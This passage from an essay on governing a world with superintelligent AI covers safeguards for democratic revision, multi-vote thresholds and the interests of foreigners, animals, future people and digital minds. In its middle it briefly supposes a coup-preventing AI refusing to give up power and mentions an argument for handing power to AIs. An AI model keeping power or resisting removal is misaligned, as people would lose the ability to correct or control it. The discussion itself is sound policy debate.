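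Protecting people's ability to revise their institutions might be enough, without protecting any particular institution. Germany's constitution comes close to this. It forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but it lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. An AI could similarly let people replace elections with lotteries, or parliaments with something nobody has invented yet, as long as they could change their minds later.

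This still locks in some things, though far fewer. The AI would have to forbid people to give up their power to make revisions, even if nearly everyone wanted to. It would also need rules for who counts as "the people", how large a majority they need and what makes a choice free, and a mistake in any of these could be permanent.

Requiring several votes, spread over many years, would help separate lasting opinions from panics. Suppose people are occasionally frightened enough to support a harmful change, so that it has a 20 per cent chance of winning any one vote, while a good change has a 90 per cent chance. If a change must win three votes ten years apart, the harmful one has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing (0.2³) and the good one 73 per cent (0.9³). This works only if the votes are independent, and they would not be if someone controlled what people read for those twenty years and could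 therefore win all three.

The protection could also be set to expire. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. But everyone would know when the AI would stop defending democracy, and a would-be tyrant could prepare for that date. It would be safer for the protection to continue unless people voted to end it.

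Another possibility is to put off all permanent decisions until the dangerous period is over. In the meantime, an AI would stop wars and coups and do nothing else. People would have decades to argue about what they wanted, with better information than anyone has now. But an AI strong enough to prevent every coup could also refuse to give up its power afterwards. Forethought's reflective AIs raise the same problem. They might free us from today's moral errors, but if people couldn't remove them, any errors of their own would be at least as hard to correct.

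The dilemma is real, but its two sides aren't equally bad. People might wait forever for a better system under a tyranny, while in a democracy they can revise, they have to wait only until enough of them want one. That is a good reason to first protect people's power to revise their system, and to leave as much else open as possible.

### Those who have no vote

Even a democracy that nobody could overthrow might produce a terrible future. Voters could honestly choose to race for superintelligence and then lose control of it. They could also get everything they wanted at the expense of those who had no vote.

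Foreigners are the most obvious example of people a democracy may fail to protect. During the Bengal famine of 1943, Britain had an elected parliament and a lively press, but Bengalis could not vote in British elections, and their starvation was unlikely to bring down a British government. Amartya Sen's argument about famines explains why British democracy did not protect Indians, as well as why they were protected once India became a democracy after independence.

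If the United States controlled the first superintelligence, nearly everyone would be in a similar position. Suppose one use of it would give each of 340 million Americans $1,000 and cost each of the other 7.9 billion people $100. Americans would gain $340 billion and everyone else would lose $790 billion, but a government that did exactly what selfish American voters wanted would still go ahead.

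Voters aren't entirely selfish, and other countries have some power of their own. A single Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands can bargain for a share of the benefits or a say in the rules. That advantage could disappear once AI can build such machines, so countries would do better to use it early.

Animals have nothing to bargain with. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Voters sometimes help. In 2018, about 63 per cent of Californians who voted backed a law giving hens, pigs and calves more space, but in 2022 about the same share of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. Democracy at least lets people who care about animals try to persuade everyone else, but the animals' welfare depends on whether those people succeed.

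Future people can't vote either, and a singularity could affect them more than anyone alive. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them. Such a commissioner is better than nothing, but couldn't stop today's voters from locking in a bad constitution.

Digital minds (AI systems or simulated people with experiences of their own) may never exist, but if they do, they could greatly outnumber humans. The Forethought essay argues that keeping humans in charge could therefore disenfranchise far more beings than handing over power would. It describes giving AIs basic political rights as one promising way to hand over power.

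Giving digital minds the vote would be difficult because software can copy itself. In a town with 100,000 human voters, a company could run 200,000 copies of one AI and outvote the humans in every election. If all the copies shared a single vote, a million digital minds with separate lives might count for no more than one person. Lawmakers could protect digital minds from cruelty without giving them votes, as they do for children. But unlike children, who get the vote when they grow up, digital minds might have to rely on human voters forever.

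The everyone-for-themselves arrangements do better for some of these groups and much worse for others.

| Without a vote | What property, a personal AI or exit could offer | What an elected government could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | Shares and AI assistants work across borders, but many people have no savings and no country willing to admit them | Aid, treaties and a share of the profits, if voters agree |
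| Animals | Very little, because they are property and can neither instruct an AI nor leave | Laws against cruelty |
| Future people | Money that today's owners choose to leave in trust | Public savings and limits on permanent decisions |
| Digital minds | Wages and contracts if the law lets them own things; otherwise somebody owns them | Protection from cruelty, and perhaps votes |

A poor foreigner with a good AI assistant might be safer than one who depended on the generosity of American voters. But animals and people who haven't been born yet can't hire anyone to protect them. Private owners can help them by buying a sanctuary or setting up a trust, but owners who don't care about them can do as they like unless an elected government stops them.

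The benevolent AI might be the best ruler for all these groups, because it would not need their votes or money to take their interests seriously. This is a stronger argument for it than efficiency, but it brings back the problem of who chooses the AI's values. If engineers trained it to share the values of today's voters, it might care as little about chickens as those voters do.
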